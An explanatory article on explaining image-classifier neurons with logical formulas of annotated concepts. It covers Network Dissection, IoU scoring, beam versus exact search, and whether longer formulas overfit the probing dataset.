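# Explaining Neurons with Logical Formulas of Concepts, and the Risk of Overfitting

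## What does it mean to explain a neuron with a logical formula?

A neural network that classifies images consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, and nobody decides in advance what any one neuron should respond to. Interpretability researchers try to work out what each neuron responds to after training. One approach compares the places in images where a neuron is strongly active with the places where people have marked water, a bed or the colour blue, and uses the best match to describe the neuron. The description can be a single label, such as "water", or a logical formula that joins several labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Researchers call such a formula a compositional explanation.

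*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines an explanation of a neuron as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. A good explanation lets a person predict which inputs will make the neuron fire. This definition does not cover what later layers do with the neuron's output.

### Neurons and activation maps

The networks in question are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer contains a set of learned filters. Each filter passes over the whole image, or over the output of the layer below, and computes a number called the activation at every position. One filter with its outputs counts as one neuron, also called a unit or a channel, and its activations for one image form a grid called the activation map. Such a neuron therefore has a separate value at each position in an image, so it can be strongly active in the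 lower left corner and inactive everywhere else.

Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced formula explanations in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, using a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise types of scene on the Places365 dataset. They examined the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. Activation maps in such late layers are much coarser than the image, so they must be enlarged before they can be compared with pixel-level labels. This is usually done by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new position an average of the nearest values in the original map, weighted by distance. The result is a smooth, image-sized blob whose edges do not follow the outlines of objects, so even a neuron that responds only to beds will not exactly match a careful outline of a bed.

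### The annotated images

In this field, a concept is a human label, such as "water", together with annotations that mark where it is present. For each image, the annotation of "water" is a mask, a grid with a one at every pixel that shows water and a zero at every other pixel. The images with these masks make up the probing dataset, which can differ from the network's training data, as it did in Mu and Andreas's work.

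The standard source is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled from five existing collections. One pixel can carry several of its labels at once: a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", as "leg" and as "black". Work on formulas mostly uses the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, put it at 22,210 images. It has 1,105 concepts, and they kept the 1,093 that had at least five samples:

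| Class | Concepts | What the mask covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | the whole image |
| Object | 518 | the outline of the object |
| Part | 96 | the outline of the part |
| Colour | 11 | every pixel of that colour |

Some classes have far more images per label than others. In Broden as a whole, a colour appears in 59,250 images on average and a scene label in 38, so a score for a rare kind of room may be based on only a few dozen images.

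The masks are also imperfect. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, used a single expert annotator for consistency, and six months later had the same person annotate 61 images again. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label both times. Some differences came from rougher or finer outlines, some from objects missed in one round, and some from naming, such as a region labeled "snow" the first time and "ground" the second.

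### Network Dissection, step by step

Every formula method discussed here extends Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues that gives each neuron one label in four steps.

1. Run all the probing images through the network and collect the neuron's activations at every position. Find the value $T_k$ that neuron $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and turn it into a mask $M_k$, which is on where the activation reaches $T_k$ and off elsewhere.
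3. Compare $M_k$ with the mask $L_c$ of every concept $c$, and compute a score for the overlap.
4. Keep the concept with the highest score.

Because each neuron has its own threshold, neurons with generally low activations and neurons with generally high activations end up with masks of about the same total size. Across 22,210 images of equal size, 0.5% of positions would equal the area of about 111 full images. The top 0.5% is a convention, and other activation ranges can be used.

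The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts positions where the neuron and the concept are both on, and the denominator counts positions where at least one is on. Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so an image with a large patch of water contributes more to the score than one with a puddle. A score of 1 means the two masks are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

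Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only for the three pets. Recall is the share of the neuron's firing that the concept covers, and precision is the share of the concept's pictures on which the neuron fires.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
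| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and precision cannot tell it from the overly narrow "dog". IoU penalises both errors.

Real scores are far lower than these. The best single labels for the 512 neurons of ResNet-18 have a mean IoU of 0.059, and Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. Scores are low partly because IoU is limited when the neuron and the concept cover areas of different sizes. If a neuron is on at 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the neuron fires only inside the concept. A label can also be useful despite a low score. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron whose IoU with "airplane" was only 0.09, in a variant of the method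 that keeps the top 1% of activations. Yet a cut-off on that neuron's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

The 2017 study also tested the labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with the neuron's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method can only return concepts that somebody has annotated, and Bau and colleagues attributed the lower rate to Broden's limited vocabulary for simple colours and textures.

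### Where a single label fails

The standard example is neuron 106 of ResNet-18, which Network Dissection labels "bullring" with an IoU of 0.049. Mu and Andreas allowed the description to contain up to ten concepts. The resulting formula included bullrings, pitches, courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball, and several labels for places where people play baseball, and it excluded football fields and railings. The IoU rose to 0.121 with three concepts and 0.169 with ten. On this reading, the neuron responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the single label that overlapped best. A reader given only that label would conclude that the neuron was devoted to bullfighting.

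That neuron at least seems to have one theme, but others respond to several unrelated inputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call these neurons polysemantic. Their example fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three shared a subtle feature, they generated images that excite the neuron, and found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Any single label for such a neuron leaves out most of what it does. Mu and Andreas found similar neurons in ResNet-18, including one whose best three-concept formula was "bookcase OR fire station OR book".

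A label can also be too broad. For example, "water" is a poor description of a neuron that fires only for water that is not blue.

### Formulas as operations on masks

The remedy is to build new masks out of the annotated ones. With concepts A and B, each operator works position by position:

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
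| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OR widens a description, so it suits a neuron with several triggers. AND narrows a description to the overlap. Mu and Andreas's search returned the formula "living room AND (sofa OR cushion)" for two neurons. The mask for "living room" covers the entire picture, and the AND limits it to sofas and cushions. AND NOT removes part of a description, such as blue water. If A and B never overlap, "A AND NOT B" is the same as A.

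La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that none of the three operators can switch on a position where both inputs are off, as the last row of the table shows. This is useful because a bare NOT would switch on such positions. "NOT bullring" is true of almost every pixel in the dataset, so it is a very poor match for a neuron that fires at 0.5% of them.

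The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it. "Water" has length 1 and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has length 3. A formula has a mask like any concept, so the IoU formula applies unchanged, and the task becomes

$$L^{*} = \arg\max_{L \in \mathcal{L}^{N}} \mathrm{IoU}(k, L)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{N}$ contains all formulas of length at most $N$. Network Dissection is the case $N = 1$. With 1,105 concepts there are already billions of formulas of length 3, and in practice researchers use beam search, which extends only the few best formulas at each length.

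In the pets example, combining labels does improve the explanation. If nobody had annotated "pet", the best single label would be "dog" at 0.67, followed by "animal" at 0.5, but "dog OR cat" would restore the perfect score.

### A better score, a truer description, a description that lasts

The same six pictures also show how a formula can overfit. The formula "animal AND NOT bear AND NOT monkey AND NOT flamingo" scores 1 as well, so nothing in the data separates it from "dog OR cat". If we add a picture of a horse, on which the neuron does not fire, "dog OR cat" still scores 1. The longer formula drops to 0.75 because it lists only the exceptions in the original six pictures, and so wrongly includes the horse.

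In machine learning, this is called overfitting. Google's teaching page *Overfitting* describes a model that matches its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that explaining a neuron is roughly learning in reverse, and they use the similarity to adapt tools from statistical learning theory. In training, one searches for a network that matches human labels, while here one searches for a human label, or a combination of labels, that matches a part of the network. Both searches use a finite sample and can overfit it. The search for an explanation maximises $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)$, the similarity between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ measured on the probing dataset $D$. Yan and colleagues distinguish this from $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$, the similarity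 over all the inputs from which $D$ is sampled.

When a longer formula scores higher, it may describe the neuron better, or it may fit chance patterns in the annotated images. The central question about these methods is which of the two happens, and how often. The question is easy to confuse because people treat three different things as one.

A higher IoU score means only that one formula matches one neuron better on one set of masks. Makinwa and colleagues object that this line of work uses IoU both to select the formula and as evidence that the formula is good.

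A formula holds on new data if its overlap with the neuron persists on images that were not used in the search. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing on such images. Images called "held-out" may be held out only from the network's training. The 2020 study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, for example, computed IoU on validation images, which the network had not been trained on, but it used the same images to choose each neuron's label.

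A truer description names what actually drives the neuron, but it may not score higher or hold up better on new photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to open sky, and nearly all the aeroplanes in the photographs are in flight. The label "aeroplane" may then hold up on any number of new photographs of the same sort and still be wrong, as a picture of a plane in a hangar would show. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) raise the same difficulty about planes and sky in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. A true description can also score lower than a false one. If the annotator of the six animals had mistaken one dog for a wolf, the score of "dog OR cat" would fall to 0.67, and "dog OR cat OR wolf" would score higher because it reproduces the mistake.

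Many of the formulas found for neurons can fail on new data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested neurons in sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity through many rarely active neurons. Of the randomly chosen neurons, 79% received a rule, and only 26% passed the held-out test. Those neurons respond to pieces of text, so the figures do not transfer to ResNet-18. It is easy to believe that ResNet-18's neuron 106 fires for many kinds of sports ground, since so many separate labels support this. But an IoU of 0.169 cannot settle whether the neuron really ignores football fields or whether the ones in this dataset just happened not to activate it.

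## How is the best formula found, and is it really the best?

The search that produced the ten-concept formula for neuron 106 scored only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas, so it may have missed a better one. If such searches often miss the best formula, then part of what people read into these explanations comes from the search rather than the neuron.

### The number of possible formulas

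La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas with at most $n$ concepts as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} o^{\,k-1}\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}(C-i)$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts and $o$ the number of operators. The product counts the ways to pick $k$ different concepts in order. The power of $o$ counts the choices of operator for the $k-1$ joins between them. With 1,105 concepts and the operators OR, AND and AND NOT, the numbers are:

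| Length | Formulas of exactly this length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 |
| 2 | 3,659,760 |
| 3 | 12,110,145,840 |

Together that is about 1.2 × 10^10 formulas, and allowing ten concepts raises the total to about 5 × 10^34. This counts "water OR river" and "river OR water" separately, but three concepts have only six possible orders, so at least two billion different formulas of length 3 remain after removing duplicates. To score each one, the computer has to build the formula's mask for every image and compare it with the neuron's mask pixel by pixel.

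The count also leaves out formulas that repeat a concept or that can't be built by adding one concept at a time, as in "((A OR B) AND C) AND NOT D". The formula "(bed AND bedroom) OR (table AND dining room)" joins two pairs, so it is not among the 5 × 10^34. Mu and Andreas define formulas broadly enough to include it, but their search never builds it.

### Beam search

Mu and Andreas use beam search, which works as follows:

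1. Score every single concept by IoU and keep the best 10.
2. Join each of the 10 to every other concept with each operator.
3. Score all the new formulas and keep the best 10 of those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the chosen length, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

The number of formulas kept, here 10, is called the beam size. At length 2, the search scores 10 × 3 × 1,104 = 33,120 new formulas. Up to length 3, it scores about 67,000 in total, or one in every 180,000 possible formulas. Each further concept adds about 33,000 more, so a search up to length 10 scores only about 300,000 formulas.

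A small example shows how the score changes during the search. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. Water covers 200 pixels, and the neuron fires on 30 of them. River covers 80 other pixels, and the neuron fires on 20 of those. Of the water and river pixels, 95 are also blue, and the neuron fires on 5 of these blue pixels.

| Formula | Pixels in formula | Shared with neuron | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
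| water | 200 | 30 | 270 | 0.111 |
| water OR river | 280 | 50 | 330 | 0.152 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 185 | 45 | 240 | 0.188 |

Adding "river" brings in 20 pixels that the neuron fires on and 60 that it does not, and the score rises. Removing "blue" loses 5 shared pixels but takes 90 pixels that the neuron does not fire on out of the union, so the score rises again. "River" alone would score 20/160 = 0.125, which is better than "water". Both concepts would normally be in the first beam, and the search can reach "water OR river" from either one.

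The formula comes from a real neuron, number 483 of ResNet-18. In Mu and Andreas's illustration, "water" scores 0.14 and "river" 0.08. Their union scores 0.15, and excluding blue raises the score to 0.16, though another figure in the same paper gives 0.13 for the full formula. The real gains are much smaller than those in the example.

### How beam search misses a better formula

Beam search ranks a formula by its current score, which can be a poor predictor of its score once more concepts are added. For neuron 56 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.0451, but La Rosa and Gilpin showed that "(table OR chair) AND dining room" scores 0.0508. The better formula is also easier to understand, since it describes tables and chairs in a dining room.

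An example with invented numbers shows the likely reason. Suppose the neuron again fires on 100 pixels. Tables cover 1,000 pixels in the dataset and chairs another 1,000, but only 100 pixels of each are in dining rooms. The neuron fires on 30 table pixels and 30 chair pixels, all in those dining rooms. Lamps cover 40 pixels elsewhere, and the neuron fires on 10 of them.

| Formula | Pixels in formula | Shared with neuron | IoU |
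|---|---|---|---|
| table OR chair | 2,000 | 60 | 0.029 |
| table AND dining room | 100 | 30 | 0.176 |
| (table AND dining room) OR chair | 1,100 | 60 | 0.053 |
| (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 140 | 40 | 0.200 |
| (table OR chair) AND dining room | 200 | 60 | 0.250 |

The search can only reach the best formula through "table OR chair", which scores just 0.029 because most tables and chairs are in other rooms. If ten other pairs score higher, "table OR chair" drops out of the beam. The search then continues from "table AND dining room", which can't lead to the best formula. Adding "OR chair" at that point would bring in all the chairs in offices and kitchens, so the search adds "lamp" instead, which improves the fit slightly and adds few false matches.

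A larger beam makes this less likely, but no beam size short of the full list rules it out.

### Skipping most of the scoring

Checking how often this happens required a faster search. La Rosa and colleagues sped up beam search with MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). They wanted to explain five ranges of activation per neuron instead of one, and plain beam search took more than an hour for a single range.

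MMESH makes a cheap, optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU before anything builds the formula's mask:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{\hat{I}}{|N| + \hat{S} - \hat{I}}$$

Here $|N|$ is the number of pixels where the neuron fires, $\hat{I}$ is the largest overlap the formula could have with the neuron, and $\hat{S}$ is a low estimate of the formula's size. The method computes these for each image and adds them up. It uses the size of each mask and its overlap with the neuron, which the search has already measured. It also uses the smallest rectangle that contains each mask and the largest rectangle that fits inside it.

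Take "water OR river" from the example above, and suppose that all the pixels are in one image. The overlap with the neuron can be at most 30 + 20 = 50. Using only the two sizes, the method would have to allow for the river lying entirely within the water. The formula could then cover as few as 200 pixels, which gives an estimate of 50/250 = 0.2. But if the outer rectangles of water and river do not overlap, the masks cannot overlap either, so the formula must cover 280 pixels and the estimate drops to the true value of 0.152.

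The other two operators work similarly. For AND, the formula's overlap with the neuron is at most the smaller of the two masks' overlaps with it, and the inner rectangles give a minimum for the formula's size. For AND NOT, the outer rectangles limit how much of the first mask the second can remove.

The search then sorts the candidates by their estimates and computes true scores from the top down. Once the next estimate is lower than the worst true score in the beam, it can stop, because an estimate is never below the true IoU and nothing further down the list could enter the beam. La Rosa and colleagues compared four versions on 100 random neurons of ResNet-18:

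| What the estimate uses | Formulas fully scored per neuron |
|---|---|
| No estimate (plain beam search) | 39,656 |
| Mask sizes only | 23,602 |
| Overlaps with the neuron, but no estimate of formula size | 5,990 |
| Overlaps, sizes and rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The time per neuron fell from over an hour to under two minutes. Neurons needed 129 scores on average, but the standard deviation was 712, so a few must have needed thousands.

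MMESH returns the same formula as plain beam search. La Rosa and colleagues prove that it finds the best formula "inside the beam", meaning the best of those that plain beam search would have scored. It still cannot find a formula like "(table OR chair) AND dining room" if the search has already discarded "table OR chair".

### Searching all the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin removed that restriction with an exact search, which they released in November 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Their search also uses optimistic estimates, but each one is for the best score a formula could reach after more concepts are added. The search therefore keeps "table OR chair" despite its low score, since the estimate allows for adding "AND dining room" later.

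The method begins by rewriting the IoU as

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{|N| + E}$$

where $I$ counts the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires and $E$ counts the formula's other pixels, called extras. In the river example, "water OR river" has 50 shared pixels and 230 extras, which gives 50/(100 + 230) = 0.152 as before.

It then separates pixels that carry exactly one label from pixels that carry several. No two concepts share a single-label pixel, so the computer can get exact totals for these pixels by addition, without looking at any mask. OR adds the two concepts' counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the first concept's count.

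Pixels with several labels are harder, because the totals do not show how far two concepts coincide. Suppose that in one image the neuron fires on $n$ pixels with several labels. The formula so far covers $a$ of them, and the next concept covers $b$. The number that the longer formula covers must lie between these bounds:

| Operator | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| OR | $\max(a, b)$ | $\min(a+b,\ n)$ |
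| AND | $\max(a+b-n,\ 0)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
| AND NOT | $\max(a-b,\ 0)$ | $\min(a,\ n-b)$ |

Applying the same rules to pixels where the neuron is off gives bounds on the extras. A precomputed table lists the pairs of concepts that never occur together in the dataset, and the counts for those pairs are exact.

The conference slides by La Rosa and Gilpin work through "dog OR white" with a handful of pixels:

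| Pixels | Dog | White | Dog OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, neuron on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One label, neuron off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Several labels, neuron on | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Several labels, neuron off | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The formula therefore shares 3 to 5 pixels with the neuron and covers 3 or 4 others where the neuron doesn't fire. If the neuron fires on six pixels, at least four of which have several labels, the IoU is between 3/(6 + 4) = 0.30 and 5/(6 + 3) = 0.56.

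To see how far a formula could still improve, the method looks up the concepts with the largest and smallest counts of each kind. In the slides, the most extras of the one-label kind that any concept has is 6, and the fewest is 0. The formula "dog OR white" already has 2 such extras, so adding one more concept will bring the number to between 2 and 8. Combining all these limits gives every unfinished formula a ceiling, which no extension of it can exceed, and a floor, which the search can certainly reach.

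The search itself then runs as follows:

1. Compute a ceiling and a floor for every single concept.
2. Find the highest floor and discard every candidate whose ceiling is below it.
3. Take the candidate with the highest ceiling. If it can still grow, join it to every concept with every operator and compute ceilings and floors for the results. If it is complete, compute its true IoU.
4. Whenever a higher floor or true score turns up, discard all the candidates whose ceilings are now too low.
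5. Stop when no candidates are left, and return the formula with the highest true IoU.

If one concept has a floor of 0.31, for example, the search can safely discard any concept with a ceiling of 0.30, along with the millions of formulas that begin with it, because none of those formulas could be the best.

Much of the engineering concerns how much computation a good ceiling takes. Totals for the whole dataset give a quick but loose estimate. Suppose that "bed" shares 100 pixels with a neuron, all in pictures of bedrooms, and "car" shares 100, all in pictures of streets. Based on the totals, "bed AND car" could share up to 100 pixels with the neuron, but counts for each image show that it shares none. La Rosa and Gilpin use the quick totals to decide which candidates enter the queue, and compute the tighter, slower estimate only for a candidate that reaches the front.

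When the search computes a formula's true IoU, it also uses the exact counts to correct the estimates for other formulas that begin the same way. This corrects the estimates for 2,000 to 3,000 candidates per neuron.

### How long the exact search takes

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 random neurons of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam size of 5 for the comparisons. They used three sets of annotations. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 25 concepts that never overlap. A version of ADE20K has 847 concepts, also without overlaps. Broden has 1,198 concepts with many overlaps. The times are in seconds per neuron:

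| Search | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 |
| Plain beam search | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |
| Beam search with MMESH | 10.4 | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search with the new estimates | 0.17 | 12 | 123 |

Where no concepts overlap, the estimates are exact and the search needs to compute only one true IoU. On Broden, the search estimated the IoU of about 128 million candidates per neuron but computed the true IoU of only 47 on average. This took about 1.5 hours per neuron, roughly as long as plain beam search. The other networks took somewhat longer, about 1.9 hours per neuron for AlexNet and 2.1 for the much deeper DenseNet-161.

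La Rosa and Gilpin compare this with about 400 million hours for scoring every formula, assuming 0.005 seconds for each. That figure seems too high, because it matches 0.005 seconds for each of 2.8 × 10^14 elementary comparisons, not for each formula. Broden's 1,198 concepts allow about 1.5 × 10^10 formulas of up to three concepts, which would take about 21,000 hours, or two and a half years, per neuron. The saving is still very large, and trying every formula for the 512 neurons of one layer would still be impractical.

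The search takes much longer than average for some neurons. When no formula fits a neuron well, thousands of candidates have similar ceilings, so the search can discard very few of them. The same happens when almost every position has several labels, as in the text data that Mu and Andreas also studied. Long formulas also slow the search, because a ceiling that allows for many further concepts is too high to rule anything out.

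Beam search therefore remains the practical choice for long formulas, and the new estimates make it faster. On the ADE20K concepts, increasing formula length from 3 to 20 concepts raised the time per neuron from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes with the new estimates, and from 0.62 to 26.6 minutes with MMESH. The exact results cover only formulas of up to three concepts, so they don't show how close neuron 106's ten-concept formula is to the best one.

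### How often beam search misses the best formula

With exact answers in hand, La Rosa and Gilpin compared them with the answers of beam search on Broden. They sorted the differences into three kinds:

- **Different concepts.** The two formulas name different concepts, and the exact one scores higher.
- **Different structure.** The two formulas name the same concepts but join them differently, and the exact one scores higher. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" at 0.036, while "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040.
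- **Equal scores.** The two formulas name the same concepts, join them differently and score the same.

The slides by La Rosa and Gilpin add a fourth network, EfficientViT, which combines convolutions with the attention layers used in language models.

| Network | Formulas that differ | Different concepts | Different structure | Equal scores | Beam search scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% | about 7% |
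| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% | about 23% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% | about 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% | about 24% |

The three middle columns are shares of the formulas that differ. The last column is a share of all neurons and excludes ties. La Rosa and Gilpin count ties as failures of beam search, but in those cases beam search did find the highest score. One tie is between "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas have the same mask and therefore the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin sensibly prefer the second formula because the first suggests an untested exception for ball pits.

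The comparison used a beam size of 5, half of what Mu and Andreas used. In most cases, a beam of 10 scores all the formulas that led to the best one in a beam of 5, plus others, so the rates are probably lower at Mu and Andreas's original setting. La Rosa and Gilpin did not measure the rates at that setting.

Where the formulas differed, the average gain in IoU was small:

| Network | Beam search | Exact search |
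|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These averages cover only the neurons for which the two searches disagreed. Averaged over all the neurons in the layer, the gain is less than 0.0004 for ResNet-18 (9% of 0.004) and less than 0.001 for the other two networks. Beam search is therefore very nearly as good as a perfect search at finding three-concept formulas with a high IoU.

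It does less well as a way of finding out which concepts to name. Some of the disagreements are harmless. For neuron 20 of AlexNet, the exact search returned "(grey OR white) AND person" and beam search returned "(person AND NOT black) AND NOT brown", which mean almost the same thing. Others would lead a reader to quite different conclusions:

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Exact search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
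| ResNet-18, 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | (pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| ResNet-18, 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
| AlexNet, 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 | (waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 |

Beam search labels AlexNet's neuron 21 as responding to roads, while the exact search finds a formula that scores 0.0032 higher and labels it as responding to floors in waiting rooms and poolrooms. For neuron 41 of ResNet-18, the difference is 0.0004, small enough that a slightly different set of images could plausibly reverse the order. When scores are this close, the best formula is not much more trustworthy than the runner-up. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different formulas can have similar scores, and suggest that a search could return all the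 formulas within some margin of the best. That would show readers when the choice was close, but give them more to read.

Many of the misses also concern neurons that no short formula describes well. La Rosa and Gilpin print the first nine disagreements, without selecting them, for each of the three convolutional networks. In seven of the nine DenseNet cases, four of the AlexNet cases and none of the ResNet-18 cases, even the best formula scores below 0.04, the threshold Bau and colleagues set for calling a neuron a detector. The 39% for DenseNet therefore partly reflects cases where beam search found a poor formula and the best one was only slightly better. La Rosa and Gilpin consider an exact answer of little interest for neurons below the threshold, and suggest running beam search first and reserving the exact search for neurons that pass it.

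La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on 50 DenseNet neurons with a wider range of activations that still included the highest ones. Beam search missed the exact answer for 33% of them, close to the 39% for the usual range. Differences in structure made up 25% of the disagreements, compared with none before, and they take this as a sign that wider ranges make it harder to join the right concepts correctly. But that 25% is only about four neurons. The overall miss rate is better evidence, and it suggests that the misses are not limited to the top 0.5% of activations.

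### What the guarantee covers

The exact search provably finds the best formula for any network and any dataset if each concept appears at most once in a formula, formulas grow by one concept at a time, and no operator can switch on a pixel where both of its inputs are off. OR, AND and AND NOT all meet the last condition, which keeps pixels without labels out of every formula, so the search never has to count them. With an operator that doesn't meet it, such as "if A then B", the rewritten IoU would no longer equal the real one and the result might not be the best.

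Which formula is optimal also depends on choices made before the search, including the list of concepts, the maximum formula length and the activation range. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responds to vertical rails, but nobody had annotated that concept, so their search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". An exact search would have been limited to the same concepts.

The formula is optimal only for the images in the probing dataset, and La Rosa and Gilpin measure the improvement over beam search on those same images. They describe the result as the ground truth that earlier searches approximated. This is true for the search problem, and later researchers can use the result to test faster searches. They also describe the higher IoU as a gain in faithfulness, but it may come from overfitting, so it doesn't establish that the formula is more faithful to the neuron.

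A perfect search may make overfitting worse. With a beam size of 5, plain beam search scored about 54,000 formulas per neuron on Broden, while the exact search in effect compares all 15 billion. Comparing more formulas makes it more likely that one matches the neuron's mask by accident, and the exact search will return that formula if it scores highest. For neuron 41, "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" scored higher than every other formula of up to three concepts on Broden. It may describe what the neuron responds to, or it may have scored highest because the dataset happened to include a few pink mountains.

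## Do the formulas describe something real in the neuron?

Mu and Andreas concluded in 2020 that most of the formulas describe something real in the neuron. In ResNet-18, mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with a single label to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little more. Overfitting could also raise the IoU, so their other evidence matters more. They inspected neurons by hand and checked whether the formulas help explain how the network classifies its inputs.

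### What people saw in the image neurons

They examined 128 of the 512 neurons, chosen at random, along with each neuron's ten-concept formula. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

| Judgement | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One theme, and the words in the formula are related | 50 | towers, bathrooms |
| One visual pattern, but the words are unrelated | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
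| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The 50 neurons in the first row are the strongest evidence that formulas describe something real. For neuron 7, the best single label, "vineyard", has an IoU of 0.057, while "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" scores 0.127. A search that was only fitting accidents of the dataset would be unlikely to pick three such similar scenes out of more than a thousand concepts.

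That argument is much weaker for the later parts of a long formula. The three-concept formula for neuron 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar", scores 0.106. Seven more concepts add ticket counters and button panels, exclude desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers, and raise the score only to 0.107. A person who sees the neuron fire on counters and bars will call the whole formula meaningful, whether or not the neuron ignores bottles. The 69% is therefore evidence about the general theme of the formulas, but provides very little evidence about their individual clauses.

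With only 128 neurons, sampling error alone puts the polysemantic share for the whole layer anywhere from about 24% to 38%. The judgements themselves are a bigger source of doubt. Mu and Andreas list the first 40 neurons of the layer without selecting them, and some of the verdicts could easily have gone the other way:

| Neuron | Three-concept formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | one pattern: debris |
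| 27 | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct | one pattern: dome-like things |
| 36 | boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier | one pattern: complex white structures |
| 4 | courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom | polysemantic: columns and chandeliers |

Another person might judge that neuron 4 detects grand buildings and that neuron 27 has no clear meaning. Mu and Andreas don't report using a second judge or measuring agreement between judges.

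Mu and Andreas also point out that single labels make many neurons look alike. Fifteen neurons share the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to a single neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique, and with ten, all of them are. They take this as a sign that the neurons are much more specialised than single labels suggest. But there are billions of possible formulas, so two neurons that respond to the same thing with slightly different masks would rarely get the same one. We should therefore expect unique formulas whether or not the neurons are that specialised.

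### Neurons that respond to sentences

Mu and Andreas tried the same method on a network for natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They studied the 1,024 neurons in the layer just before the output, using 10,000 sentence pairs as the probing dataset. Each neuron has one activation per pair, so the IoU is computed over pairs instead of pixels. A neuron counts as firing when its activation is above zero.

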